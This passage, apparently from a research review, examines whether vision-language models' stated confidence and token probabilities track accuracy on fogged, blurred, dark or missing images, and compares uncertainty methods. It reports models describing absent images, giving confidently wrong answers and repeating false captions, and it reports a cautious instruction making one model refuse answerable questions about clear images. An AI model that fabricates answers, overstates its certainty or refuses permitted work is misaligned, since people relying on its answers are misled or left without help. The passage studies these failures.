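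He then tested whether a threshold chosen on clean pictures still works on damaged ones. He set the threshold so that each compressed model answered the 90% of clean pictures on which its token probability was highest. With the same threshold, the larger model answered 39% of the pictures in severe low light and 44% in severe glare, and made no mistakes in either condition. It gave about 40 answers per condition, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The small compressed model answered 65% of the pictures in severe glare and gave wrong answers to 12% of all pictures.

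Both food studies found a large drop in accuracy in low light, but the size of the drop differed. Qwen2-VL-2B was right 22% of the time in the first study and 60% in the second, although the model, the dimming and the number of pictures were the same. In the second, Ferdous gave credit to correct replies even if they ignored the requested format, which may explain some of the difference. The size of the drop evidently depends on the details of the test.

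Token probability can also be uninformative on undamaged images. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, gave a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2,000 open-ended questions about ordinary photographs. The model's average token probability was 99.9%, and no answer scored 90% or lower, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was less overconfident on these questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.228, compared with 0.443 for Qwen. But SmolVLM2 was severely underconfident when it wrote captions, so a confidence threshold that suited one task would have failed on the other.

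Erol concludes that the larger model's token probability is useless for deciding when to defer. But his evidence is about calibration, and tiny differences between 99.8% and 99.99% might still rank right answers above wrong ones. He measured confidence only on clean pictures, and not in a separate blur test where each model went from 100 right answers out of 100 to 97.

### Confidence in fog

In *How Murky*, a study from October 2026, the researchers measured the damage in physical units. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, using an estimate of how far away each part of the scene was. The share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance z is

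$$t = e^{-\beta z}, \qquad \beta = \frac{3.912}{V}$$

where V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object almost disappears. At a visibility of 10 metres, about 14% of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through. The distances are only estimates, so the visibilities are approximate too.

Five small open models had to name an object inside a red box, choosing from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 97% of the time at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6 metres and 38% at 7.8 metres. At 3.9 metres it was at chance. The other models lost accuracy over roughly the same range. At just under 2 metres, when all five were near chance, the four that gave usable numbers had these averages:

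| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 90% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 93% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 61% | 84% |

Qwen3-VL-4B is a partial exception. Its stated confidence fell while its token probability stayed high, the reverse of the pattern in Ferdous's studies. Developers therefore can't assume that token probability will respond to image damage better than stated confidence does in every model.

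Changing the wording of the request helped little. Fauzan and Surya told two of the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence rose from 90% to 96%, and InternVL3.5-2B's was 90%, the same as for clean images. Asking how likely the answer was to be correct lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence to 73%, but its accuracy on those images was 22%. The form of the question mattered more for InternVL3.5-2B. When it was asked to confirm or deny the object's name, its stated confidence in the thickest fog fell to 40%, and its accuracy was 50%.

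Confidence stated in words may be no more reliable than confidence stated in numbers. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models labelled their confidence low, medium or high. Across four models, corrupting the inputs raised the share of wrong answers labelled "high" from 17% to 32%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.058 to 0.105. The test corrupted text, images and audio together, so it is unknown how much of these increases came from the images.

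Fauzan and Surya also found that some earlier tests may have missed the problem because the models' accuracy barely changes across the five standard fog levels from ImageNet-C. Those levels correspond to visibilities of roughly 55 to 110 metres. A model that always states 95% confidence would look well calibrated if it were tested only at those levels.

### Models that reason over images

Better reasoning may improve stated confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, used only clean images to compare ordinary instruction-following models, models that reason in text before they answer, and two 2025 OpenAI models (o3 and o4-mini) that can also use the image while reasoning.

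On MMMU-Pro, the benchmark of professional knowledge, the image-reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had ECEs of 0.047 and 0.174. OpenAI's text-reasoning model o1 had an ECE of 0.245, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had 0.321. Accuracy explains little of the difference between o3 and o1, which were right 74% and 70% of the time. The gap was larger on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, where o3 had an ECE of 0.111 and o1 had 0.447, with accuracies of 56% and 51%. The image-reasoning models' advantage was not uniform, since o4-mini had an ECE of 0.388 on MathVista, another mathematics set. Both image-reasoning models are closed OpenAI models, so Xuan and colleagues could not establish why they are better calibrated.

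They also gave models the same problems as pictures and as text. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. So even with sharp pictures, its stated confidence did not reflect the extra mistakes it made when reading problems from images.

The proposed remedy is a two-step prompt. The model first describes the picture and states its confidence in the description, then answers the question and gives a confidence that takes the first one into account. Across all the picture problems, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.431 to 0.365 and that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 0.467 to 0.424. The larger model's accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which alone would cut an overconfident model's ECE by about 0.033, or half of the improvement.

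Separating the picture from the question might help more with damaged images, because the first step gives the model a chance to notice the damage. Xuan and colleagues did not test this. The fog results give some reason to doubt it, at least for small models, because an explicit reminder about unclear images did not lower their confidence.

### Current commercial models

The most relevant test of current models concerns detail lost when a provider shrinks a large photograph. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Each question included the option that the image did not show enough detail to tell, and the models also stated their confidence. The researchers sent each photograph whole, then as an overview with up to nine enlarged tiles. When a model was right with the tiles but wrong with the whole photograph,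 shrinking had most likely removed the detail it needed.

The table shows how four models answered the whole photograph in those cases.

| Model | Chose "not enough detail" | Wrong answer, confidence below 70 | Wrong answer, confidence 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

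All four models recognised the problem about half of the time. In the remaining cases, the Claude models usually stated low confidence, while the Gemini models always stated at least 70. OpenAI's service rejected most of these photographs as too large, so its models' confidence is hard to compare.

The table covers only cases in which the model was wrong, so it does not show how often the Claude models were unsure of a right answer. Vohra and Xu partly address this with a test in which they sent the whole photograph first and added tiles only if the model chose "not enough detail" or stated confidence below 70. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 82.9% under this rule, compared with 72.4% for whole photographs and 83.5% when it always received tiles. The rule saved about a third of the image data. The Gemini models scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower under the same rule than when they always received tiles.

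Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed each model three examples at a given level of damage and, before it answered any questions, asked what percentage of 100 similar questions it would get right. Of 25 small and mid-sized open models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and 23 predicted too large a drop, often to zero. Similar models are instead overconfident in individual answers, so a model can evidently predict that blur will lower its accuracy without lowering its confidence when it answers a question about a blurred picture.

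Commercial models predicted the effect of image damage more accurately than open models did. Kim and Moon compared each model's forecast with a simple baseline, the average drop in other models. Across blur, noise, compression and occlusion, the forecasts of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points less accurate than this baseline, respectively. The open models' forecasts were 15 points less accurate on average.

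The older results therefore hold for some current models but not others. Developers can't assume that a current Claude model will state 90% confidence regardless of the image. Confident wrong answers remain common in the two Gemini models, at least when fine detail is missing, and small open models from 2025 and 2026 behave much like their predecessors. Neither November study tracked the stated confidence for each answer as noise, blur or darkness increased, so the experiment by Borszukovszki and colleagues still needs to be repeated on current commercial models. Vohra and Xu ran every model at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change the results.

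### Is stated confidence a measurement?

All these studies treat stated confidence as an instrument reading and test whether it matches accuracy. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls this a category error. On this view, "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report of what she saw. We trust a witness if her confidence fits the reasons she gives and falls when something undermines them, and if her account is consistent with what she could see.

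The paper includes a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The test conditions were noise, hidden parts of the image, challenges in the text, and pressure to change an answer without any new reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker.

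The argument matters in practice to someone who has only one answer to judge. A blind user can't calculate an ECE from one medicine label, but can notice the inconsistency if an assistant says that glare hides part of the dose and then claims to be 98% sure of the dose.

The best reply is that stated confidence can work as a measurement, whatever kind of statement it is, if someone has tested it for the model and task in question. Vohra and Xu's rule for the Claude models used stated confidence this way and recovered most of the accuracy lost to shrinking. Researchers can also detect the failure in the 30-item test by calculating calibration separately for each level of damage, as Borszukovszki and colleagues and Ferdous did. The objection is stronger against a single average over all images, which can hide a model's failure on the damaged ones.

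Another of Vohra and Xu's results supports part of the objection. They showed models printed codes that were too small to read. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stated a confidence of 70 or more in 98% of these cases. In all of those high-confidence cases, the model had said that the code was unreadable and the number referred to that judgement, so it did not show overconfidence about what the code said. Software that read only the number would have treated a correct warning as a confident reading.

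## Why do models stay confident without clear visual evidence?

When a photograph is too dark or blurred to read, a model can still produce an answer from other sources. The question makes some answers more likely than others, an expectation called the language prior. Documents supplied with the image may also suggest an answer, and the model may misjudge how much to rely on them relative to the image. Training and instructions may also encourage the model to answer rather than express doubt. Researchers can test these explanations by changing only the image, the training examples or the instruction. Where they have only observed a correlation, the cause remains uncertain.

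### Answers about missing images

The simplest way to isolate the language prior is to remove the image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays and number plates, and sent them without any images to commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

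In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis and told it that an image was attached when none was, as might happen after a failed upload. They did this 200 times in each of five medical fields. The model diagnosed disease far more often than it reported normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

The effect also occurs with blank and unrelated images, not just missing files. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) report that 14 models gave unsupported answers 57–75% of the time in a test that included such images.

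Models often answer correctly without the image. On six standard benchmarks, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy when the images were removed. Luck accounts for some of this, since a model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored every large vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions therefore contains many clues to the answers, although the commercial models may not use the same clues as the small model.

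Models do use images when they have them, but how much their answers depend on the images varies greatly by subject. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, then tested the models on the rest with images. The models scored 67–73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions but only 15–23% on the remaining microscopy questions, about what random guessing among five options would give.

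These experiments show that the language prior can produce a fluent, assured answer by itself, but not how much it contributes when the model is given a blurred image. Asadi and colleagues also say that they inferred their account of what happens inside the models. For example, GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They take this as a sign of a separate, more cautious way of answering. But the new instruction also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

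### Measuring what the question gives away

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose a measure of how much the question alone helps a model, the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

$$PHI(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, Q is the question, and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". A positive value means the question makes the correct answer more likely.

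Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the options are yellow, green and brown. The probabilities here are invented. With the empty prompt and the options, the model gives yellow a probability of 0.40 and green 0.30. With the real question, it gives yellow 0.80 and green 0.15. If the banana in the photograph is yellow, the index is log(0.80/0.40), or 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the banana is green, the index is log(0.15/0.30), or −0.69.

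The question pushed the model towards yellow in both cases. A negative index can therefore mean that the model has a language prior favouring a wrong answer, rather than no prior at all. A wrong prior is the more dangerous of the two when the photograph is too dark to show the right answer.

For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on a set of expert medical questions and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. If the logarithms are natural, the correct answer typically became about 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro and about a third less probable on VQA-RAD.

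Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that when models answer without visual support, the text is sometimes enough to pick an answer. In other cases, as in radiology, they suggest that the model forms an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answers from that. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two open models to recognise unsupported answers, and the classifiers did best on the radiology questions.

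They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is correlational. They counted an answer as unsupported if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. By that definition, a correct reading of an X-ray can count as unsupported if the model would have guessed the same answer without it. A simpler possible explanation for the negative index in radiology is that the questions steered the model towards wrong answers.

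In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took yes/no radiology questions that MedGemma, Google's medical model, had answered correctly and confidently, and added noise or blur to the images until its performance broke down. At that point, the model was more likely to keep answering instead of choosing "I don't know" when the index was high. The index predicted this choice only weakly (AUROC 0.65–0.67), and classifiers trained on MedGemma's internal states predicted it far better. Hao and Floresca did not vary the language prior alone, so they could not establish that it caused the model to keep answering.

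### Weighing an image against a document

Many systems search for documents related to an image and give them to the model with the question. The model should give a clear document more weight than an unreadable photograph, and a sharp photograph more weight than a document that contradicts it. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, November 2026) compared four open models with an ideal observer, a mathematical standard for combining independent evidence.

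Basavaraj and Chandel used 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, such as "What animal is shown in the image?" In the clean condition, the model received a sharp photograph and a caption containing the correct answer. In the adverse conditions, they blurred or cropped the photograph, added captions with the key word changed, or supplied a caption that contradicted the photograph.

To see how a model combines the two sources, they measured LO, the logarithm of the caption's claim's probability divided by that of the photograph's answer. They then fitted two weights:

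$$LO(I,T)-LO(\varnothing)=w_I\,[LO(I)-LO(\varnothing)]+w_T\,[LO(T)-LO(\varnothing)]$$

LO(I) comes from the photograph alone, LO(T) from the misleading caption with a blank picture, LO(I,T) from both together, and LO(∅) from neither. An ideal observer adds up the evidence, so both of its weights are 1.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, adverse | ECE, adverse | Image weight | Text weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
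| InternVL3-8B | 93% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 94% | 49% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 93% | 41% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The two LLaVA models gave too much weight to text relative to the image, and InternVL3 gave too little. InternVL3 was also poorly calibrated, so giving text too much weight can't be the general explanation for misplaced confidence.

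Basavaraj and Chandel judged each model against its own reading of the photograph, so a model that misread a blurred photograph with great certainty could still have ideal weights. They also fitted one pair of weights to sharp, moderately blurred and heavily blurred photographs together, so the results do not show whether the models relied less on the images as blur increased.

Blur and misleading captions together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. With one correct caption, InternVL3 was right on 93% of sharp photographs and 97% of heavily blurred ones, because it could take the answer from the caption. Adding 20 misleading captions to the correct one reduced its accuracy on sharp photographs to 49%. With both blur and misleading captions, accuracy was 43 points lower than the sum of the two effects would give, which puts it at about 10%. The same calculation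 gives 5–7% for the other models.

A random pick from the 21 captions would be right about 5% of the time. Only the photograph could show which caption was correct, so even an ideal observer would have failed once it was unreadable, but with low confidence. Basavaraj and Chandel report calibration for the adverse conditions as a whole, so the models' confidence in this condition is unknown.

They also tested whether the model preferred particular answers by swapping what the photograph and caption described. For example, one item might pair a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat, and its partner would do the reverse. In 28–41% of such pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, whether the photograph or the caption supported it. Some of its apparent trust in the caption was therefore a preference for a particular answer.

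Current commercial models are also affected. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 97% of 500 clean items but on 60% when the caption contradicted the photograph. It repeated the false caption in 34% of those cases. Google's service does not provide token probabilities for this model, so Basavaraj and Chandel could not measure its calibration.

### Training without examples of declining

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that standard training gives a model little reason to check whether the image supports its answer. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues compared the lowest average penalty for a model that ignores the image, $L_{text}$, with the lowest for one that uses it, $L^*$:

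$$L_{text}-L^*=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. When the answer is largely predictable from the question, this quantity is small and training barely favours a model that uses the image. Standard training data also pair each question with the right image, so the model never learns what to do when the image is blank or belongs to another question.

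To test this, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples and kept the other settings the same. An automated judge counted how often each copy answered as if a blank or wrong image showed what the question asked about.

| Examples used in training | Unsupported answers, blank or wrong image | Refusals, right image | Accuracy, right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 2% | 49% |
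| Right images only | 96% | 0% | 56% |
| Right and blank images | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77% | 0.4% | 57% |
| Right, blank and wrong images | 6% | 22% | 52% |

Training on right images alone more than doubled the unsupported answers and also raised accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image did not solve the problem, and the training had to include examples with wrong or blank images. Training on blank images alone eliminated unsupported answers to blank images, but the model still gave unsupported answers for more than 90% of wrong images.

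This is good causal evidence because only the training examples differed. The exact rates are less certain because people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions found that it overcounted unsupported answers, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

The effect partly carried over to blurred images. The copy trained on all the image types refused 22% of questions when the right image was sharp and 75% at the heaviest blur, while the original model's refusals rose much less. Ahmed and colleagues did not check which blurred images were still readable, so some of those refusals may have been unnecessary.

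### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a guess is then always worth making. If a model has a 30% chance of reading a medicine label correctly, guessing earns 0.30 points on average and declining earns none. With a penalty of 3 points for an error, guessing would earn 0.30 − 0.70 × 3, or −1.8 points. In general, a penalty of L makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds

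$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular language-model benchmarks and found that the vast majority give no credit for declining. The image benchmarks that force a choice among listed answers create the same incentive.

In another experiment, four commercial models answered factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject the safer version. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it made any particular model overconfident.

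Text models provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The study did not test images, though it is reasonable to guess that the same would happen with them.

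Human preferences may add to the problem. Some models learn from a reward model, software that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models learn to sound confident whether or not they are right, because people often prefer confident answers.

Models may learn confidence figures as stock phrases from their training text, which would explain why their stated confidence barely changed in Ferdous's food test. But Ferdous did not vary the training text, so his result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

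### Instructions to answer and instructions to be careful

Instructions are the easiest of these causes to test, because researchers can change them without retraining the model. Asadi and colleagues repeated their missing-image test with a common benchmark instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", and most models described the missing image 90–100% of the time. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and without explanation, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 90%. After they trained the model with their full method, which includes blank and wrong images, the same instruction raised the rate only from 14% to 16%.

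Cautious instructions make models less likely to answer without clear visual evidence, but they can also make models refuse questions about clear images. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (August 2026), Gupta and Chakraborty told three open models to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question under the ordinary instruction but refused 28–56% of them under the cautious one, depending on the benchmark. For example, when asked whether there was a fork in a picture, it changed its answer from "Yes" to "Not visible". Gupta and Chakraborty attribute this to safety alignment, but they varied the prompt, not the safety training.

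To test whether the models still used the image when they refused to answer, researchers blurred each image heavily and measured how much the score of the first word of the original reply changed. The scores changed for refusals as well as for answers, so the image still influenced the refusals. This alone does not show that the model could have answered correctly, because the first word of a refusal may be "Not", which doesn't indicate what the answer would have been.

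Gupta and Chakraborty tested that more directly in a second experiment. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when it refused and when it answered, then subtracted this difference while the model generated its reply. On everyday questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals fell from 32% to 9% and its correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, so most of the answers it had withheld were right.

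The results were less convincing on yes/no questions about whether an object was present. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals fell from 56% to 1%, but its correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30, so the additional answers were no more accurate than guessing. Phi-3-Vision did much better on the same questions, with correct answers rising from 55% to 85% and wrong ones falling from 9% to 5%. The intervention shows that this internal difference helps control refusal, but the models could have answered correctly in only some of the cases where they refused.

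Gupta and Chakraborty also found that the models' token-level uncertainty was broadly similar whether they answered or refused. The researchers did not ask the models questions about the blurred images, so it is unknown whether a cautious instruction produces more refusals as images get worse.

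## Can better confidence signals be built?

As Ferdous points out, temperature scaling cannot create a signal that is not there. Researchers have therefore looked for signals in how a model behaves, such as whether its answer changes when software repeats the question, adds noise to the image or hides part of it. Others have trained models to state their confidence more accurately. Several of these methods clearly beat stated confidence on ordinary images. There is less evidence on blurred and dark images, and the gains there are smaller.

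### Repeating the question

Semantic entropy is high when a model answers the same question several times, usually ten, and the answers differ in meaning. A smaller language model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.

Suppose a model reads the dose on a dark label as "500 mg" five times, "half a gram" once, "850 mg" three times and "50 mg" once. The first two readings mean the same thing, so the groups contain six, three and one replies:

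$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten different replies would give an entropy of 2.30. If the software counted "half a gram" as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.17, and a difference in wording would look like doubt about the dose.

### When every answer is the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy misses a mistake when the model repeats it in every reply. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that called a pictured bag a "pouch" every time, so the entropy was low even though the answer was wrong. They attribute this to the randomness affecting only the choice of words. If the visual tokens already strongly indicate the wrong object, every run starts from the same misreading.

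The researchers measured semantic entropy on misleading images for which Qwen2.5-VL had given wrong answers. To gauge how certain the model's interpretation of each image was, they passed the visual tokens through the layer that normally scores possible next words. They counted a token as confident if it matched a few words strongly and uncertain if it matched many words weakly. Semantic entropy was high for images with uncertain tokens but low for those with confident tokens, even though all the answers were wrong.

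Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE) changes the image instead of relying on random wording alone. The system makes ten copies of the picture, adds slight Gaussian noise to each, and asks the unchanged question once per copy. With the noisy copies, the replies about the bag included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". The system groups the replies by meaning, picks the most typical reply $p_k$ in each group, and calculates

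$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of replies in group k and d is the distance in meaning between two typical replies. With the three groups from the dose example and a distance of 1 between every pair, u is 0.54. The result depends on how well the comparison model judges distance, a limitation that Ta and colleagues acknowledge. If it judged "50 mg" and "500 mg" to be close, the score would understate a tenfold disagreement about the dose.

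The table shows how well each signal separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) on A-OKVQA, a set of everyday photographs with questions that require common sense.

| Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noisy copies | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

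Most of the improvement over semantic entropy came from the noise, and the new formula added at most 0.02. A developer who already uses semantic entropy could get most of the benefit by sending noisy copies. ViLP is a harder set that includes images contradicting what the question leads one to expect. On that set, VSE raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 0.66 to 0.67 for Gemma 3.

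The method may measure a model's general sensitivity to noise rather than ambiguity in the picture. Ta and colleagues checked this by adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answers, and got an AUROC of 0.79. Adding noise only to the rest of the picture gave 0.75. The location of the noise therefore matters, but noise in irrelevant areas works nearly as well, so general sensitivity probably accounts for much of the signal.

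Ta and colleagues tested ambiguous images, not degraded ones. VSE can detect a mistake only if small changes to the image change the answer. When a label is completely black and the model answers from its language prior, slight noise may not change the answer, and the VSE score would then be low for the worst photographs.

Earlier methods also change the wording of the question. VL-Uncertainty, for example, blurs the image and rephrases the question at the same time. Ta and colleagues found that the wording then influences the replies more than the image does. In tests with several wordings and several noisy copies of the image, an average of 54% of the replies in each group of Qwen2.5-VL's replies came from a single wording and 39% from a single copy. Models are sensitive to phrasing even when the image is clear, so variation caused by rephrasing is a poor sign of a degraded image.

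### Measuring what the image contributed

If a model really reads an answer from a picture, hiding the relevant part should make it less certain. VAUQ builds a score on this idea. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, a different team from the one behind DarkQA, first let the model answer normally and calculate its predictive entropy, which is the token entropy averaged over the answer:

$$H(y\mid v,t) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{w} p(w\mid y_{<i},v,t)\,\log p(w\mid y_{<i},v,t)$$

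Here v stands for the visual tokens, t for the question, M for the length of the answer and w for each possible token. The software then finds the image patches that received the most attention, meaning the largest weights in the model's middle layers while it generated the answer. It hides a fixed share of them and recalculates the entropy for the same answer. The increase is the image-information score:

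$$IS_{core} = H(y\mid v_{masked},t) - H(y\mid v,t)$$

The final score subtracts a multiple of this increase from the original entropy:

$$s_{VAUQ} = H(y\mid v,t) - \alpha\, IS_{core}$$

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose α is 1 and two answers both have an entropy of 0.2. Hiding the key patches raises the entropy to 1.2 for the first answer and to 0.3 for the second, so their scores are −0.8 and 0.1. VAUQ gives a higher score to the second answer, which hardly depended on the picture, whereas entropy alone would not distinguish between the two.

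ViLP is a good test of this because it pairs ordinary images with images that contradict common knowledge and uses the same question for both. The table gives the AUROC for each part of the score.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | LLaVA-1.5-7B, contradictory | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Image-information score | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
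| VAUQ (both combined) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Entropy was no better than chance when the image contradicted the language prior, but the image-information score made up for most of that weakness. Across four models and four benchmarks, VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 comparisons with eight other methods, although some leads were as small as 0.001. Park and colleagues tuned α and the share of patches to hide. When they applied the values from one benchmark to another, the AUROC fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

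In principle, VAUQ should suit degraded images. If a photograph is too dark to help, hiding part of it should change little, and the score should rise. But the method assumes that the model attends to the right patches, and blur or darkness might disrupt its attention.

### Tests on poor photographs

Wang and colleagues provide the best independent check, using the poor photographs taken by blind users in VLM-UQBench. They measured how well each score separated 150 such photographs from 150 clean ones. This is easier than identifying wrong answers, since a model can be right about a poor photograph. They also compared the more elaborate methods with simpler versions of the same methods.

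| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Entropy without hiding anything | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| VAUQ with randomly hidden patches | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy with the same sampling settings as VL-Uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| BICR | 0.90 | 0.87 |

VAUQ barely outperformed plain entropy for Qwen2.5-VL. Its advantage was larger for Gemma 4, but hiding random patches worked almost as well there, so the attention step added little. The margins of error in this benchmark are 0.04 to 0.07, so a difference of 0.02 is too small to justify choosing one method over another. VL-Uncertainty did slightly worse than the simpler method it is based on.

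BICR is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it answers. Wang and colleagues trained it on 430 questions about synthetic scenes, each labelled by whether the model had answered correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was the best detector of poor photographs, but it was close to chance (0.54) on another set, mostly questions that left it unclear which object in the picture they referred to.

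Some of these results may reflect refusals, and sampling ten extra answers is of little use if the first answer is already that the photograph is too blurred to read. Gemma 4 refused to answer 71% of questions about poor photographs and 3% of those about clean ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. The number of words in the reply distinguished poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.77 for semantic entropy under the benchmark's main settings. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling score fell to 0.67 for Gemma 4 and to 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

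The harder test is whether a score identifies answers that damage has made wrong. Wang and colleagues applied blur, darkening, noise and other damage to images of simple synthetic scenes. They also misspelled and shuffled words in the questions. They then measured how well the scores identified new errors on questions that each model had answered correctly before the changes.

| Score | Median AUROC, score after the damage | Median AUROC, change in score |
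|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| P(true) | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Semantic entropy, which needed ten extra answers, was hardly better than token entropy from a single answer. The comparison is not exact because the token-based figures exclude the Gemini models, which do not expose token probabilities. Even so, a developer who can read token probabilities should test token entropy before adopting semantic entropy.

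P(true), the model's judgement of its own answer, was among the better signals in Seifi and colleagues' tests on ordinary pictures, but here it was no better than guessing. On the blind users' photographs, Gemma 4 gave higher P(true) values to its answers about poor pictures than to those about clean ones, giving an AUROC of 0.29. When Wang and colleagues asked for a short phrase instead, the AUROC rose to 0.79. A signal that reverses when the prompt changes needs to be tested with the exact prompt the finished system will use.

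### Combining token probability and stated confidence

Token probability and stated confidence often disagree, and a system can learn how much to trust each. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, do this without changing the vision-language model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, collect both signals from one reply, and feed five quantities into a small formula:

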